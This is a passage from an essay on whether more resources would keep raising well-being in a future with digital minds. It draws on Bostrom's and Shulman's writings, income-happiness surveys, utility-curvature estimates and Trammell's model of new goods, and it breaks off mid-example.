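# Whether more resources keep adding to well-being in a future with digital minds

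## The question and the terms it needs

For people today, extra wealth adds less to well-being the more of it they already have. A raise that transforms a poor family's life makes little difference to a rich one. Philosophers who write about the long-term future have asked whether this pattern would still hold if technology could rebuild bodies and minds, and if there were digital minds, which run on computer hardware and have a well-being of their own. If it does, a very rich civilisation could use a small fraction of its wealth to give every person nearly everything they can benefit from. Otherwise, however much anyone has, more may still add substantially to their well-being.

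*Astronomical Waste*, a 2003 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, reaches this question indirectly. Most of the paper concerns lives that never come to exist while the energy of the stars goes unused. Bostrom multiplied the roughly 10¹³ stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, by the computing power that a mature technology might draw from each, 10⁴² operations per second. He then divided by a typical estimate for the human brain, 10¹⁷ operations per second. On these figures, each century of delay in settling the supercluster forgoes about 10³⁸ human lives. He also considered person-affecting views, on which what matters is how existing people, or people who will exist anyway, fare. On such a view, lives that never begin are no loss. But some people now alive might, with luck and better medicine, live long enough to use those resources themselves,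 which raises the question of how good that would be for them.

Bostrom thought the answer "not obvious" and gave arguments on both sides. Ordinary experience suggests that once people have covered their basic needs, more material resources soon make little difference. Bill Gates, for example, does not seem dramatically better off than many people of much more modest means. But a civilisation able to settle a supercluster may well have technology that offers "new ways of converting resources into well-being". People might use resources to greatly expand their mental capacities or to prolong their subjective lives indefinitely. Subjective time is time as a mind lives through it, which differs from clock time if the mind runs faster or slower. Bostrom also thought it "by no means clear" that the value of additional health and mental power must fall sharply above some level.

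### Three premises, none of them asserted

The hopeful side of the passage comes to this:

1. Advanced technology will provide new ways of turning resources into well-being.
2. Some of these ways can absorb vast amounts of resources.
3. The well-being that each further unit of resources adds does not fall sharply as the amounts grow.

If all three hold, access to astronomical resources would be astronomically good for the person who had it. All three are necessary. For example, a pill that made people content for life for the price of an aspirin would be a new way of turning resources into well-being, but it would give nobody a reason to want astronomical resources.

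Bostrom said only that this may be so. He wrote that the new ways "may well" appear, presented the third premise as something nobody has ruled out, and made the conclusion conditional with an "if". That was enough for his purpose, since a small probability of an enormous benefit can still count for a lot in an expected-value calculation, and so in a judgement about how much risk to take for such a future. But anyone who cites the passage as a claim that resources *will* go on adding to well-being has read too much into it.

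Seventeen years later, *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) suggested what looks like the opposite. It said that an outcome in which humans had 0.01% of all resources and digital minds had the rest might be at least 90% as desirable, from an ordinary human perspective, as one in which humans had everything. The reason it gave was that digital minds would make astronomical wealth possible.

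David Mathers (2022) compared the two texts in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a commentary written for Arb Research. Mathers complained that the step from a huge economy to the 90% figure is missing, and suggested that the most likely step is that further resources do not help humans much once every human has reached some high standard of living. Bostrom had doubted exactly this in 2003. Mathers still found no "crisp inconsistency", because both texts are tentative.

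It seems logically consistent to say that each claim is possible, but they could hardly both be true of the same people. If a person's well-being rose in proportion to resources, 0.01% of a fortune would bring 0.01% of the well-being that the whole fortune could bring, not 90%.

Some of the tension may come from the word "ordinary". Shulman and Bostrom start from the limits that human biology places on how long people live, how much joy they feel and how much they can benefit from further resources. The 2003 passage is about technology that lifts those limits. In a footnote to the 2020 paper, Shulman and Bostrom grant that enhanced humans, or uploaded ones (people whose brains have been scanned and whose minds now run on a computer), could share at least partly in some of the goods open to digital minds. So how much a person can benefit from a fortune may depend on how far they are willing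 to change themselves with such technology.

### Minds, resources and well-being

A digital mind may be a copy of a particular human brain or a design with no human model. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, list features that could set such minds apart: quick and easy copying, different running speeds, exotic architectures and motivations, and potentially indefinite lifespans. A program without well-being, however clever, is a tool, and more hardware cannot make things go better for it. Shulman and Bostrom assume without argument that a suitably built AI could be conscious, and much of what they write about the pleasures of digital minds depends on this.

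Resources here are matter, energy and computing hardware, or the wealth that buys them. Well-being is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. Philosophers disagree about what that consists in, and Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, sort the main accounts into three:

- **Hedonism**: well-being depends on good and bad conscious experiences.
- **Preference satisfaction**: well-being depends on getting what one wants, in some sense of "wants".
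- **Objective list**: well-being also depends on goods such as knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty.

Today the choice among them makes little practical difference, because money, education and health help people on all three accounts. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that this would probably stop being true once a civilisation could design minds as it liked. A designed being might live in bliss with no knowledge and no friends, or have every wish granted and feel very little.

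What it would take for resources to keep adding to well-being also depends on the theory of well-being. For a hedonist, resources have to produce more pleasant experience or more intense pleasure. On the preference account, a designer could settle the matter in advance by choosing the mind's preferences. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a mind that prefers that at least fourteen stars exist. The universe already satisfies that preference, so more resources would add nothing, but a mind that wanted as many stars as possible would always have more to gain. On an objective list theory, the answer may differ for each good on the list. Shulman and Bostrom think that some goods, including intellectual virtue and achievement, could go far beyond the human range. Mathers objects that if the best lives hold a balance of goods, a mind that pursued one of them to an extreme might end up with a worse life.

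### Returns that fall, and ceilings

Marginal well-being is the well-being that one more unit of resources adds. Economists, and Bostrom in the 2003 passage, call this marginal utility. Returns diminish when marginal well-being falls as resources grow. Diminishing returns are compatible with two very different futures, as a small example shows.

Suppose that the first unit of resources gives a person 8 points of well-being, the next 4, the next 2, the next 1, with each unit adding half as much as the one before. Four units give 15 points, and a million give just under 16. Well-being in this case is bounded, meaning that no amount of resources can raise it above a ceiling, here 16 points. If each *doubling* of resources instead adds 5 points, returns still diminish, because each doubling takes twice as many units as the last, but there is no ceiling.

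Even without a ceiling, well-being can rise much more slowly than resources. Multiplying a person's resources by a billion takes about thirty doublings, which add 150 points under the second rule. That is much more than 5, but nowhere near a billion times more. For the benefit in the 2003 passage to be astronomical, well-being has to roughly keep pace with resources over an enormous range, not just keep rising forever, and "sharply" in the third premise has to mean that it does.

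Years of life can show diminishing returns, just as money can. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, grants that most people may find ten extra years more desirable when added to a life of 30 years than when added to one of 1,390. He presents this as a likely feature of people's current preferences, which leaves some room to doubt that the later decade would do the person less good. Gustafsson and Kosonen, in *Prudential Longtermism*, discuss the 2003 idea that someone now alive might live enormously long, and for much of their argument they compare expected numbers of years before and after the next century. That comparison is fair only if later years are about as good as earlier ones, which they explicitly assume. They also concede that if very long lives inevitably became neutral, neither good nor bad to live, developing the technology to prolong them would make no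 difference to well-being in that distant period.

There is a further gap in the third premise, between the goods and their price. Bostrom's doubt in 2003 was about extra health and mental power, not about the resources that pay for them. The marginal well-being of *resources* is a product:

(extra life or mental power per unit of resources) × (well-being per unit of extra life or mental power)

Additional resources can add less well-being either because each further good is worth less or because it requires more resources. A person's thousandth century might be as good as the first but take far more resources to provide. Shulman and Bostrom expect something similar when digital minds use more hardware to run faster. At low speeds, doubling the hardware nearly doubles the subjective time, but each further increase takes more resources as the hardware nears the limits of technology. An argument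 that resources never have diminishing returns must therefore show both that good things keep their value and that providing them doesn't take ever more resources.

Bostrom and colleagues call a value "resource-satiable" if a small part of a very rich economy could satisfy it. They expect that such an economy could "nearly max out" many values that have diminishing returns, but they add the qualification "over reasonable expenditure brackets", which leaves open what happens when spending goes far beyond anything now familiar. A resource-hungry good, by contrast, is a source of well-being that keeps yielding much more as far more resources go into it. In these terms, the 2003 passage raises the possibility that human beings will one day have access to resource-hungry goods, and the 2020 suggestion is plausible only if such goods make up a small part of what an ordinary human can want.

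### A human, a digital mind, a population

The question of whether more resources keep adding to well-being can be about a human living among digital minds, a single digital mind, or everyone together. These three versions can have different answers, and it is easy to mistake an argument about one for an argument about another.

Bostrom's 2003 passage and the 90% figure from 2020 are both about humans, and neither depends on how much digital minds can enjoy. In the 2020 proposal, digital minds matter to human well-being as the source of the wealth. The well-being gained from additional resources might diminish steeply for humans but not for digital minds.

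Shulman and Bostrom introduced the term super-beneficiary for a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources. A super-beneficiary might get more from its first unit of resources than any human could and still reach a ceiling soon afterwards. The mind with the preference about fourteen stars, for example, may be extraordinarily efficient, if satisfying such a preference counts towards well-being at all, but it would gain nothing from more resources once the preference was satisfied. To show that digital minds would *each* benefit from a large fortune, one has to show that their marginal well-being stays high as their resources grow, which does not follow from their being able to live happily on few resources.

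Adding people can keep raising total well-being even when each person's well-being has a ceiling. If 100 units of resources all go to the person whose well-being can never exceed 16 points, they yield just under 16 points. If they are divided equally among twenty-five such people, each person gets four units and has 15 points of well-being, for a total of 375. Each person still has diminishing returns, but the total grows in proportion to resources as long as each new person needs no more resources than the earlier ones. On the total view, which takes a population's value to be the sum of the well-being in it, the outcome with twenty-five people is far better. On a person-affecting view, if twenty-four of them would not otherwise have existed, their happiness is no reason to prefer that outcome, and the original person is nearly a point worse off.

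Mathers pointed out that Shulman and Bostrom shift between individuals and groups. Their definition of a super-beneficiary applies to a single being, but the first path to super-beneficiaries they list is fast copying, which would make digital minds numerous without making any of them better at turning resources into well-being. Mathers added that large numbers don't show that digital minds as a group would be more efficient than humans as a group, only that their total well-being would be large. He allowed that the passage might simply be in the wrong part of the paper, and the abstract does distinguish the collective benefits of mass-produced minds from the superhuman capacities of individual ones.

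The 2020 proposal relies on two of the answers at once. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that 99.99% of the resources would give the super-beneficiaries about 99.99% of the value that a total utilitarian could hope for, so returns for the population hardly diminish. The remaining 0.01% may still give humans 90% of what they could hope for, which means that returns for humans diminish very steeply.

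## Why more resources add less and less to human well-being

Economists usually describe diminishing returns with this formula:

u(c) = (c^(1−γ) − 1)/(1−γ)

Here c is a person's consumption, measured in multiples of a bare subsistence income, and u is the resulting well-being, which the formula sets to zero at subsistence. A small increase in consumption adds well-being in proportion to c^(−γ), so the higher the curvature, γ (gamma), the faster the value of extra consumption falls. Doubling consumption halves the value of a further unit when γ is 1 and cuts it to a quarter when γ is 2. When γ is exactly 1, the formula would divide zero by zero, so economists use the natural logarithm of c, which the formula approaches as γ gets close to 1.

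The table gives the well-being that results from four different curvatures. The units are arbitrary, so only comparisons within a column mean anything.

| Consumption (multiples of subsistence) | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 1.25 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 2.3 | 1.75 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 18 | 4.6 | 2.7 | 0.99 |
| 1 million | 1,998 | 13.8 | 3.9 | 0.999999 |
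| Ceiling | none | none | 4 | 1 |

Under logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same 0.69 to well-being, without limit. Whenever γ is above 1, the term c^(1−γ) shrinks towards zero as consumption grows, so well-being cannot exceed 1/(γ−1). At γ = 2, for example, the formula simplifies to u = 1 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of subsistence. A tenfold rise from subsistence then gives 90% of the attainable well-being, and any further increase, however large, could add only the remaining 10%.

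So well-being is bounded if γ is above 1 and unbounded otherwise. An astronomical benefit would require well-being to grow roughly in proportion to resources, so γ would have to be close to zero.

### Income and happiness

Researchers have studied how well-being changes with income by asking people how their lives are going. Kahneman and Deaton (2010), in *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being*, analysed more than 450,000 responses to a daily Gallup survey of US residents. Respondents rated their lives on a ladder scale from 0 to 10 and answered yes-or-no questions about whether they had felt emotions such as enjoyment, worry or sadness the day before.

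Ladder scores kept rising with the logarithm of income, but daily emotions stopped improving at about $75,000 a year. People in households with incomes above $120,000 scored 0.23 of a step higher on the ladder than those at $90,000 to $120,000, who scored 0.23 of a step higher than those at $60,000 to $90,000.

Many scholars had claimed that life evaluation levels off too, once people have met their basic needs. Stevenson and Wolfers (2013), in *Subjective Well-Being and Income*, tested this with Gallup data from 155 countries and found no levelling off. Average ladder scores rose by 0.25 standard deviations for each increase in income by a factor of about 2.7 (one log unit) in countries below $15,000 per head, and by 0.67 in richer ones. They also compared people within 98 countries, and in 61 of these, well-being rose more steeply with log income above a household income of $15,000 than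 below it. They show that equal *percentage* gains in income go with roughly equal gains in reported well-being, so an extra dollar goes with a much smaller gain for a rich person than for a poor one.

The plateau in daily emotions depends partly on how the questions are asked. For *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year* (2021), the psychologist Matthew Killingsworth used smartphones to ask 33,391 employed US adults at random moments how they felt, on a continuous scale from "Very bad" to "Very good". Across 1.7 million answers, well-being rose linearly with the logarithm of income, with a slope of 0.109 up to $80,000 and 0.110 above it. He pointed out that with yes-or-no questions, more than 70% of answers from even the poorest group were already at the maximum for positive feelings, which left little room to detect improvement.

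Killingsworth and Kahneman then reanalysed the smartphone data together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, and found that both earlier results were partly right (*Income and emotional well-being*, 2023). Among the least happy 15 to 20% of people, happiness rose with income up to about $100,000 and then levelled off. Among people in the middle, it rose steadily with log income across the whole income range. Among the happiest 30%, it seemed to rise faster above $100,000, although this was statistically clear only at the 85th percentile of happiness.

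All these effects are small. On a 100-point scale, the median person in a household with an income of $250,000 was about five points happier than the median person in one with $15,000, or a little over one point per doubling of income. Kahneman and Deaton had found that a fourfold difference in income mattered to daily emotions about as much as a weekend does, and less than a third as much as a headache.

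### The very rich

Few people in these surveys were rich. Only 1.2% of Killingsworth's sample had household incomes above $500,000. In one US poll that Stevenson and Wolfers used, only eight people had incomes above that much, and all of them said they were "very happy".

*Happiness of the Very Wealthy* (Diener, Horwitz and Emmons, 1985) reports a survey sent to 100 people on the Forbes list of the richest Americans, each worth at least $125 million, and to a comparison group of 100 people chosen from telephone directories in the same areas. The 49 rich respondents reported being happy 77% of the time, while the 62 respondents in the comparison group reported being happy 62% of the time. Average life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 6, was 4.77 for the rich and 3.70 for the comparison group. But 37% of the rich respondents were less happy than the average person in the comparison group.

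*The Amount and Source of Millionaires' Wealth (Moderately) Predict Their Happiness* (Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues, 2018) used far larger samples, from 17 countries. Among 2,129 people worth at least $1.5 million, average life satisfaction varied only from 5.79 to 5.97 out of 7 across wealth bands, with no sign of a gain over the lowest band until wealth passed $8 million. In a second sample of 2,026 millionaires, the gain appeared only above $10 million.

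*Money and Happiness* (Killingsworth, 2024) compared the Forbes group and the first group of millionaires with 33,269 US earners. According to BNN Bloomberg's *You Can Never Have Too Much Money, Happiness Researcher Finds* (2024), the wealthy groups averaged between 5.5 and 6 out of 7, people earning around $100,000 averaged about 4.6, and the poorest averaged just above 4. The gap between wealthy and middle-income people was nearly three times the gap between middle- and low-income people. Killingsworth concluded that middle incomes are far from the peak of the curve.

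This is good evidence against an early plateau, but it is compatible with steeply diminishing returns. Diener and colleagues expected most of the Forbes group to have incomes above $10 million a year. That is about seven doublings above $75,000, while $75,000 is only about two doublings above a low income. If well-being rose with the logarithm of income, the gap would therefore be at least as large as the one Killingsworth found. When shifted onto the 1-to-7 scale, the Forbes group's score is 5.77, almost the same as that of people with $1.5 million to $2.9 million in the later study, whose fortunes were over forty times smaller. Well-being may therefore rise even more slowly among the rich than a logarithmic curve implies, but the evidence for this is weak because the Forbes group had only 49 people and the two surveys were nearly thirty years apart.

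It is also hard to tell how much of the difference is due to the money. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Money Buy Happiness for Millionaires?* notes that the 2024 comparison does not prove that money causes happiness. German millionaires tend to be more emotionally stable and extroverted than the general population, according to a survey of more than 1,100 of them reported by the press service idw. Such people might be happier at any income. Lottery wins come closer to an experiment. Donnelly and colleagues describe a study of 137 people who won about $200,000 on average. The winners had more mental stress in the year they won and slightly better psychological well-being after two years.

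### What people's choices imply about curvature

*The Marginal Utility of Income* (Layard, Mayraz and Nickell, 2007) estimates γ directly from six happiness surveys that together covered more than 50 countries, and reports values between 1.19 and 1.34. These values are just above the dividing line of 1, so they imply that well-being has a ceiling, but a distant one. Reaching 90% of attainable well-being takes about 900 times subsistence at γ = 1.34 and about 180,000 times at γ = 1.19.

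Such a curve is hard to distinguish from a logarithm using survey data. Suppose that happiness rises by five points between $15,000 and $250,000, as in the smartphone study. At about $61,000, halfway up in percentage terms, a logarithm predicts a gain of 2.5 points and a curve with γ = 1.25 predicts 2.9, a difference of less than half a point on a 100-point scale. The curves differ much more at incomes above those in the data. With γ = 1.25, no increase in income could add more than another five points to the happiness of a household on $250,000, whereas under the logarithm each further seventeenfold rise would add five points.

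Treating ratings as amounts of well-being is also a problem. Stevenson and Wolfers assume that each step between answers stands for an equal difference in well-being, an assumption they call "ad hoc". If steps near the top of the scale stand for larger differences than steps near the bottom, the well-being gained from more resources diminishes more slowly than the ratings suggest, or faster if they stand for smaller differences.

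Economists can avoid rating scales by inferring γ from behaviour, such as choices under risk. Imagine a gamble with equal chances of halving your income for good or raising it. If γ = 1, the gamble is fair when the raise would double your income. If γ = 2, no raise is large enough, because losing half your income would lower your well-being by as much as an infinite fortune would increase it. The more reluctant people are to gamble, the higher the γ economists infer.

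The other way is to look at how people spread their spending over time. A person with a high γ dislikes spending much more in some years than in others, and so shifts little spending from one year to another to earn interest. In the simplest models, when the interest rate goes up by one percentage point, planned spending grows faster by one percentage point a year if γ is 1, and by half a point if γ is 2.

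Those models use the same γ for both kinds of choice, but the attitudes involved are different. Someone who takes a gamble will live through only one of its possible outcomes, while someone who saves will live through both the lean year and the good one. A person might hate gambling and yet be quite willing to wait. Other motives also affect these choices. Fear of loss or a mortgage makes people more cautious about risk than diminishing well-being alone would, while impatience and limits on borrowing affect how they spread spending over time. These differences help explain why the two methods give different values.

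In *Relative Risk Aversion*, Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2025) collected 1,021 estimates of risk aversion from 92 studies that separate attitudes to risk from choices over time. Published estimates were too high on average because some results are more likely than others to be published. After correcting for this publication bias, they found a mean of 1 in economics and of 2 to 7 in finance.

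The upper end of that range is hard to believe as a measure of well-being. At γ = 7, someone with twice a subsistence income would have 98% of the well-being that resources could ever give them. Investors' caution probably reflects much more than how quickly extra money becomes less useful. Estimates from economics and from happiness surveys agree more closely, and both put γ near 1, where a small error in the estimate could change whether well-being has a ceiling.

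### Where the diminishing comes from

People buy what they need most first, so additional money goes to things they need less. Consistent with this, Killingsworth found in 2021 that higher income was associated mainly with fewer bad feelings up to $80,000 and mainly with more good feelings above that. Trouble paying regular bills accounted for 38% of the link between income and happiness. Poverty also makes other misfortunes worse. Kahneman and Deaton found that among people in households with less than $1,000 a month, having a headache was associated with a 32-point rise in the percentage reporting sadness or worry, compared with 19 points in households with at least $3,000.

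Any buyer, human or digital, who can rank the options will start with the best value for money, so later purchases tend to do less good per dollar. An exception is an expensive good that can't be bought in parts, such as a cure, where the last dollar needed may do more good than all the dollars saved before it. How fast returns fall depends on how much worse the thousandth purchase is than the first. For humans it is usually much worse, because food, warmth and basic medicine do so much good for so little money.

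Satiation is a narrower limit because it applies to each pleasure separately. A second dinner adds little to the first, and a third would be unpleasant, because the human body can hold only so much food. People can partly get around this by switching to something else, which may be why overall well-being keeps rising with income. Money also can't fix some troubles. Killingsworth and colleagues suggest that heartbreak, bereavement and clinical depression may explain why income above $100,000 did so little for the least happy group. Better medicine might at least relieve depression, so part of this limit comes from present technology rather than a permanent feature of human nature.

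People also get used to what they have, which Kahneman and Deaton call adaptation. They point out that if two people whose incomes have long differed by $100,000 suddenly traded places, one would feel joy and the other misery, but the usual difference in their well-being is much smaller than those reactions suggest. Diener and colleagues add that aspirations may rise with income, so the higher income still does not seem like enough.

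But people do not seem to adapt completely. *Economic development and emotional well-being*, a study of 33 European countries, found that everyday emotions were better in richer countries and also improved as a country grew richer, though it does not claim to establish the cause. Habituation is a feature of the human nervous system. A faithful digital copy of a human brain would presumably inherit it, but physics does not require a mind to stop enjoying what it has. This is why the possibility of redesigning pleasure matters so much to whether more resources would keep adding to well-being.

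Enjoying things also takes time, and money cannot add hours to the day. Killingsworth found in 2021 that people with higher incomes were more likely to say they had too little time for what they were doing. Among people equally short of time, happiness rose more steeply with income. Knowledge at Wharton's *More Money Makes People Happier, but Not at Work* describes his later study of nearly 30,000 employed adults, in which happiness rose with income outside work but, for most people, not during it. Higher earners also worked longer hours, so they had less time to benefit from their money.

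These diminishing returns come partly from how societies organise work. Income earned by other household members was associated with greater happiness both at work and outside it, perhaps because it brings the benefits of income without the demands of a better-paid job. But even someone who never works has only about sixteen waking hours a day to enjoy their wealth, a limit set by the speed and length of a human life.

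The last cause is competition for positional goods, which people value because they have more than others or have what others cannot. In 1977 the economist Fred Hirsch argued that such goods make up a growing part of what people want as they get richer. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* applies this point to a future of abundance. However rich a society becomes, only one person can own the finest house on the bay. Control over one's work may be partly positional too, since not everyone can be the boss. In Killingsworth's study, people earning $200,000 to $600,000 were the happiest at work, and he suggested this was because high positions bring more control.

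Someone who wants to outbid a rival for a positional good can always use more money, so their returns may fall slowly. But when everyone's wealth doubles, the ranking stays the same and nobody gains an advantage. Diener and colleagues used relative income to explain why Americans had not reported greater happiness since the Second World War, although their real incomes had risen dramatically. *Income and Well-Being* found that relative and absolute income both reduce negative emotion, but that only relative income improves positive emotion. The European results, and the studies Stevenson and Wolfers cite of countries that grew richer, suggest that not all the benefit is relative. Competition for rank depends on how minds relate to one another, so it would persist among digital minds if they cared about rank.

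### Beyond the reach of the surveys

The widest comparison in these studies is between the Forbes group and its neighbours, who had an average net worth of $122,000. A fortune of $125 million is about a thousand times as much, or ten doublings. If ten billion people divided up the computing power that Bostrom estimated for the Virgo Supercluster, each would have as much as 10²⁸ human brains, which is 93 doublings from a single brain. Extending a curve from the first ten doublings to the other 83 takes a lot of guesswork, even if what those resources could buy stayed the same.

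Ordinary rating scales could not measure an astronomical benefit. If each doubling adds just over one point, a person who starts at the midpoint of a 100-point scale would reach the top after about forty doublings, and the scale could not show any further improvement. The top of Gallup's ladder stands for "the best possible life for you", which people presumably judge by the lives they know about. If new technology made far better lives possible, the same person in the same circumstances might choose a lower step.

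The surveys also reflect only what money could buy at the time, and new products may change how much a fortune adds to well-being. Nobody on the Forbes list in 1983 could spend $125 million on another century of healthy life or on a larger mind. The richest respondents had better houses and more freedom than their neighbours, but they had the same kind of brain and the same number of hours in a day.

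## New goods, and whether they need many resources

The economist Philip Trammell, in *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, argued that a curve relating wealth to well-being in one period may not apply to another period with different goods. He imagined a society, the Golden Horde, whose only consumption good is horses. Its economists would probably find that each additional horse adds less to well-being, and that well-being approaches a ceiling. Yet a middle-class American today seems better off than anyone could be with unlimited horses and nothing else. If well-being depends on a single quantity called consumption, either the American consumes more than an infinite amount or the Horde consumed nothing. Neither makes sense, so Trammell rejected the idea of one curve for all periods.

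Trammell supposed that everyone in the Horde got a million horses, to take rank out of the comparison. A lone owner of a million horses would have been a great lord, and might have enjoyed that more than modern comforts. With the horses given to everyone, a middle-class rider would still be middle-class, and Trammell's intuition is that the American would be doing better.

A real example is Nathan Rothschild, the richest person in the world in the 1830s, who died in 1836 of an infection that $10 worth of antibiotics could probably cure today. *When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) uses this example, and James Pethokoukis quotes it in *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI*.

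Many economists would respond that official statistics overstate inflation and so greatly understate how much people consume today, and that a better price index would make one curve fit again. William Nordhaus proposed valuing a new kind of good by finding the income at which people without it would be as well off as they now are with it. Trammell replied that in some cases no such income exists. If Rothschild could buy only the goods of 1836, no fortune would have been large enough to make up for the lack of later ones. The method does work for a loaf of bread twice the usual size, because anyone could have bought two ordinary loaves instead.

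### A separate ceiling for each good

Trammell's model replaces the single quantity of consumption with a separate quantity for each of the L distinct goods on sale. Each good contributes to well-being according to the standard formula u, with the same curvature γ > 1, so the well-being from any one good has a ceiling of 1/(γ−1). Someone who doesn't buy a good gets zero well-being from it. A person's total well-being is the sum over all L goods.

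Suppose that all goods cost the same. Because returns diminish within each good, a buyer gains by moving money from a good they have plenty of to one they have little of, until they spend the same on each. If they spend c in total, each good gets c/L, and

well-being = L · u(c/L)

As spending grows, well-being approaches L/(γ−1). More money brings a person closer to the ceiling, and more distinct goods raise it.

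When γ is 2, spending x on one good gives 1 − 1/x points of well-being. Someone who spends a million units on a single good gets just under 1 point. Someone who spends only a hundred units, a ten-thousandth as much, but divides them equally among ten goods gets 0.9 points from each, or 9 in total.

At γ = 2, a person must spend ten units on each good to reach 90% of the ceiling, so c = 10L. That takes a hundred units if ten goods are on sale, and ten thousand if a thousand are. In this model, a wider range of goods also raises the amount of resources worth having.

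A buyer who can't afford much of every good does best to leave some out. At γ = 2, spending exactly two units on a good gives the best value, so people with little money spend two units on each of as many goods as they can. The table shows well-being when people spend in the best way.

| Spending | 1 good on sale | 10 goods | 1,000 goods | Unlimited goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
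| 100 | 0.99 | 9 | 25 | 25 |
| 10,000 | 0.9999 | 9.99 | 900 | 2,500 |
| 1 million | 0.999999 | 9.9999 | 999 | 250,000 |

In the last column, well-being rises in proportion to spending. Each good has diminishing returns, but spending as a whole does not, because there is always another good the buyer hasn't tried. The hopeful reading of Bostrom's 2003 passage depends on this pattern, which requires a huge number of goods. Someone with 10²⁸ units to spend would need 5 × 10²⁷ distinct goods, each as valuable as the first and no more expensive. A person who lives to eighty has fewer than two billion waking seconds in which to enjoy them.

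Real households don't behave quite as the model predicts. Chai, Kiedaisch and Rohde (2023), in *The Saturation of Household Spending Diversity*, measured how evenly British households spread their spending across categories between 1990 and 2015. As poor households got richer, they spread it more evenly, but above a certain income they concentrated it again. Different households concentrated on different things, so an income group's total spending could keep getting more varied even as each household's became less varied. Any one person may therefore care about far fewer goods than are on sale. Variety still matters, because people want different things. Chai and colleagues also found that models with one average household can greatly underestimate the value of variety, because they leave out how much tastes differ.

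Most economic models of new products assume that goods are substitutes, so enough of some goods can make up for not having others. In Trammell's model goods are complements, and no quantity of one can replace another. He accepts that real goods are of both kinds, so L should count only goods different enough to raise the ceiling.

Treating all goods as substitutes can have strange results. In many growth models, researchers must divide their effort among more and more goods. *The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* (2026) calculates that in these models, permanently cutting the variety of goods to early modern levels would be about as good for people as multiplying their consumption by a hundred. Trammell (2026) explains in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* that such models usually treat goods as highly substitutable, so people would gain from faster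 growth in fewer goods. It is hard to believe that anyone would be better off with a hundred times as much of what a household could buy in 1600.

### How fast the ceiling rises

Trammell suggested estimating the growth of L from interest rates. He starts from the premise that people act as if γ is high when they avoid risk but low when they save. New goods could explain why. Someone facing a gamble today compares different amounts of money to spend on today's goods. Someone who saves will probably be richer later, but will also have more kinds of things to buy. If their spending and the range of goods both double, they spend as much on each good as before, and an extra unit of money is worth just as much to them.

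In the model, the interest rate r has to make up for people's impatience, δ, and for the falling value of money as they spend more on each good:

r = δ + γ(g_c − g_L)

Here g_c is the yearly growth rate of consumption and g_L is that of the range of goods. Rearranging gives

g_L = g_c − (r − δ)/γ

How fast the range of goods grows depends heavily on γ, whose value is disputed. Suppose, for illustration, that consumption grows by 2% a year and that the interest rate exceeds the rate of impatience by two percentage points. If γ is 4, the range grows by 1.5% a year, and the ceiling doubles about every 46 years. If γ is 2, the range grows by 1% a year. If γ is 1, the average that Elminejad and colleagues found in economics, the range doesn't grow.

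People might also behave this way because they expect to develop expensive habits, or to need more money to keep up with richer neighbours. Trammell mentioned both explanations and did not claim that new products were the main cause. The cause matters here because people with expensive habits or richer neighbours would want more money in the future without being any better off for having it.

Trammell and Jones used another method that doesn't require counting goods. They started from the value of a statistical life, which economists calculate from how much people will pay, or give up in wages, to reduce a small risk of death. If workers want an extra $1,000 a year to accept one more death per 10,000 workers, the value is $10 million. In theory, this value equals the well-being a person expects from the rest of their life divided by the well-being that one more dollar would bring. Economists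 can use interest rates to estimate how the well-being from one more dollar changes over time, and then work out how fast lifetime well-being grows.

By this method, lifetime well-being in the United States may have risen more than fivefold since 1940. A conventional calculation, which applies one fixed curve to the growth of consumption, gives roughly a doubling. Trammell and Jones suggest that new and better goods explain the difference because they raise the ceiling on well-being.

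The estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. If the right interest rate is four percentage points above the rate on US Treasury bills, lifetime well-being has fallen by more than half since 1940. Even in the main estimate, the version based on wages in risky jobs has lifetime well-being growing by 10.1% a year in the 1940s and falling by 0.5% a year between 1980 and 2024. The internet and the smartphone arrived in those later years, so it is odd to credit new goods with the overall rise. Trammell and Jones also point out, in a passage that Pethokoukis quotes, that people may pay more to avoid death because they fear it more, for instance after losing their belief in heaven.

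A more basic objection is that many new goods replace old ones. A phone with a camera adds less to the life of someone who already owns a camera. Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2026) describe growth as a process in which firms improve a technology until they run out of ideas, and then firms with newer ideas replace them. If most new products do the old job a little better, they add to well-being more as the bigger loaf does than as antibiotics did.

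In *New Products*, Mukherjee, Pellegrino and colleagues estimated the benefits of new products from how stock prices reacted when companies announced them between 2002 and 2021. They estimated gains of around 0.2 to 0.4% of yearly US GDP, mostly from a small minority of announcements. These gains are measured in money, though, and what a person would pay for a life-saving drug depends on how much they have. A few goods may have raised the ceiling on well-being by more than these figures suggest.

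A commenter on *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* judged that new goods have "significantly mitigated but not overturned" the fall in the value of extra money as people get richer. This seems the most reasonable view of the past. New goods have probably raised the limit on how much well-being money can buy, but not fast enough for well-being to keep pace with wealth.

### Cheap new goods

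In Trammell's model, every good costs the same and takes the same amount of money to enjoy fully, so a longer list of goods always makes a bigger fortune worth having. But new goods don't always need many resources. Antibiotics cured infections that no amount of money could cure before, yet someone cured by one course gains nothing from a second.

Suppose someone invents a good that gives everybody 5 points of well-being and needs almost no resources. In the earlier example with ten goods and γ = 2, a person with a hundred units would go from 9 points to 14, while the ceiling would go from 10 to 15. That person would have 93% of the attainable well-being instead of 90%. A fortune could still add only one point. If the new good also replaced something expensive, a fortune would add even less. For example, anyone with a cheap pair of headphones can now hear music that once required hiring an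 orchestra.

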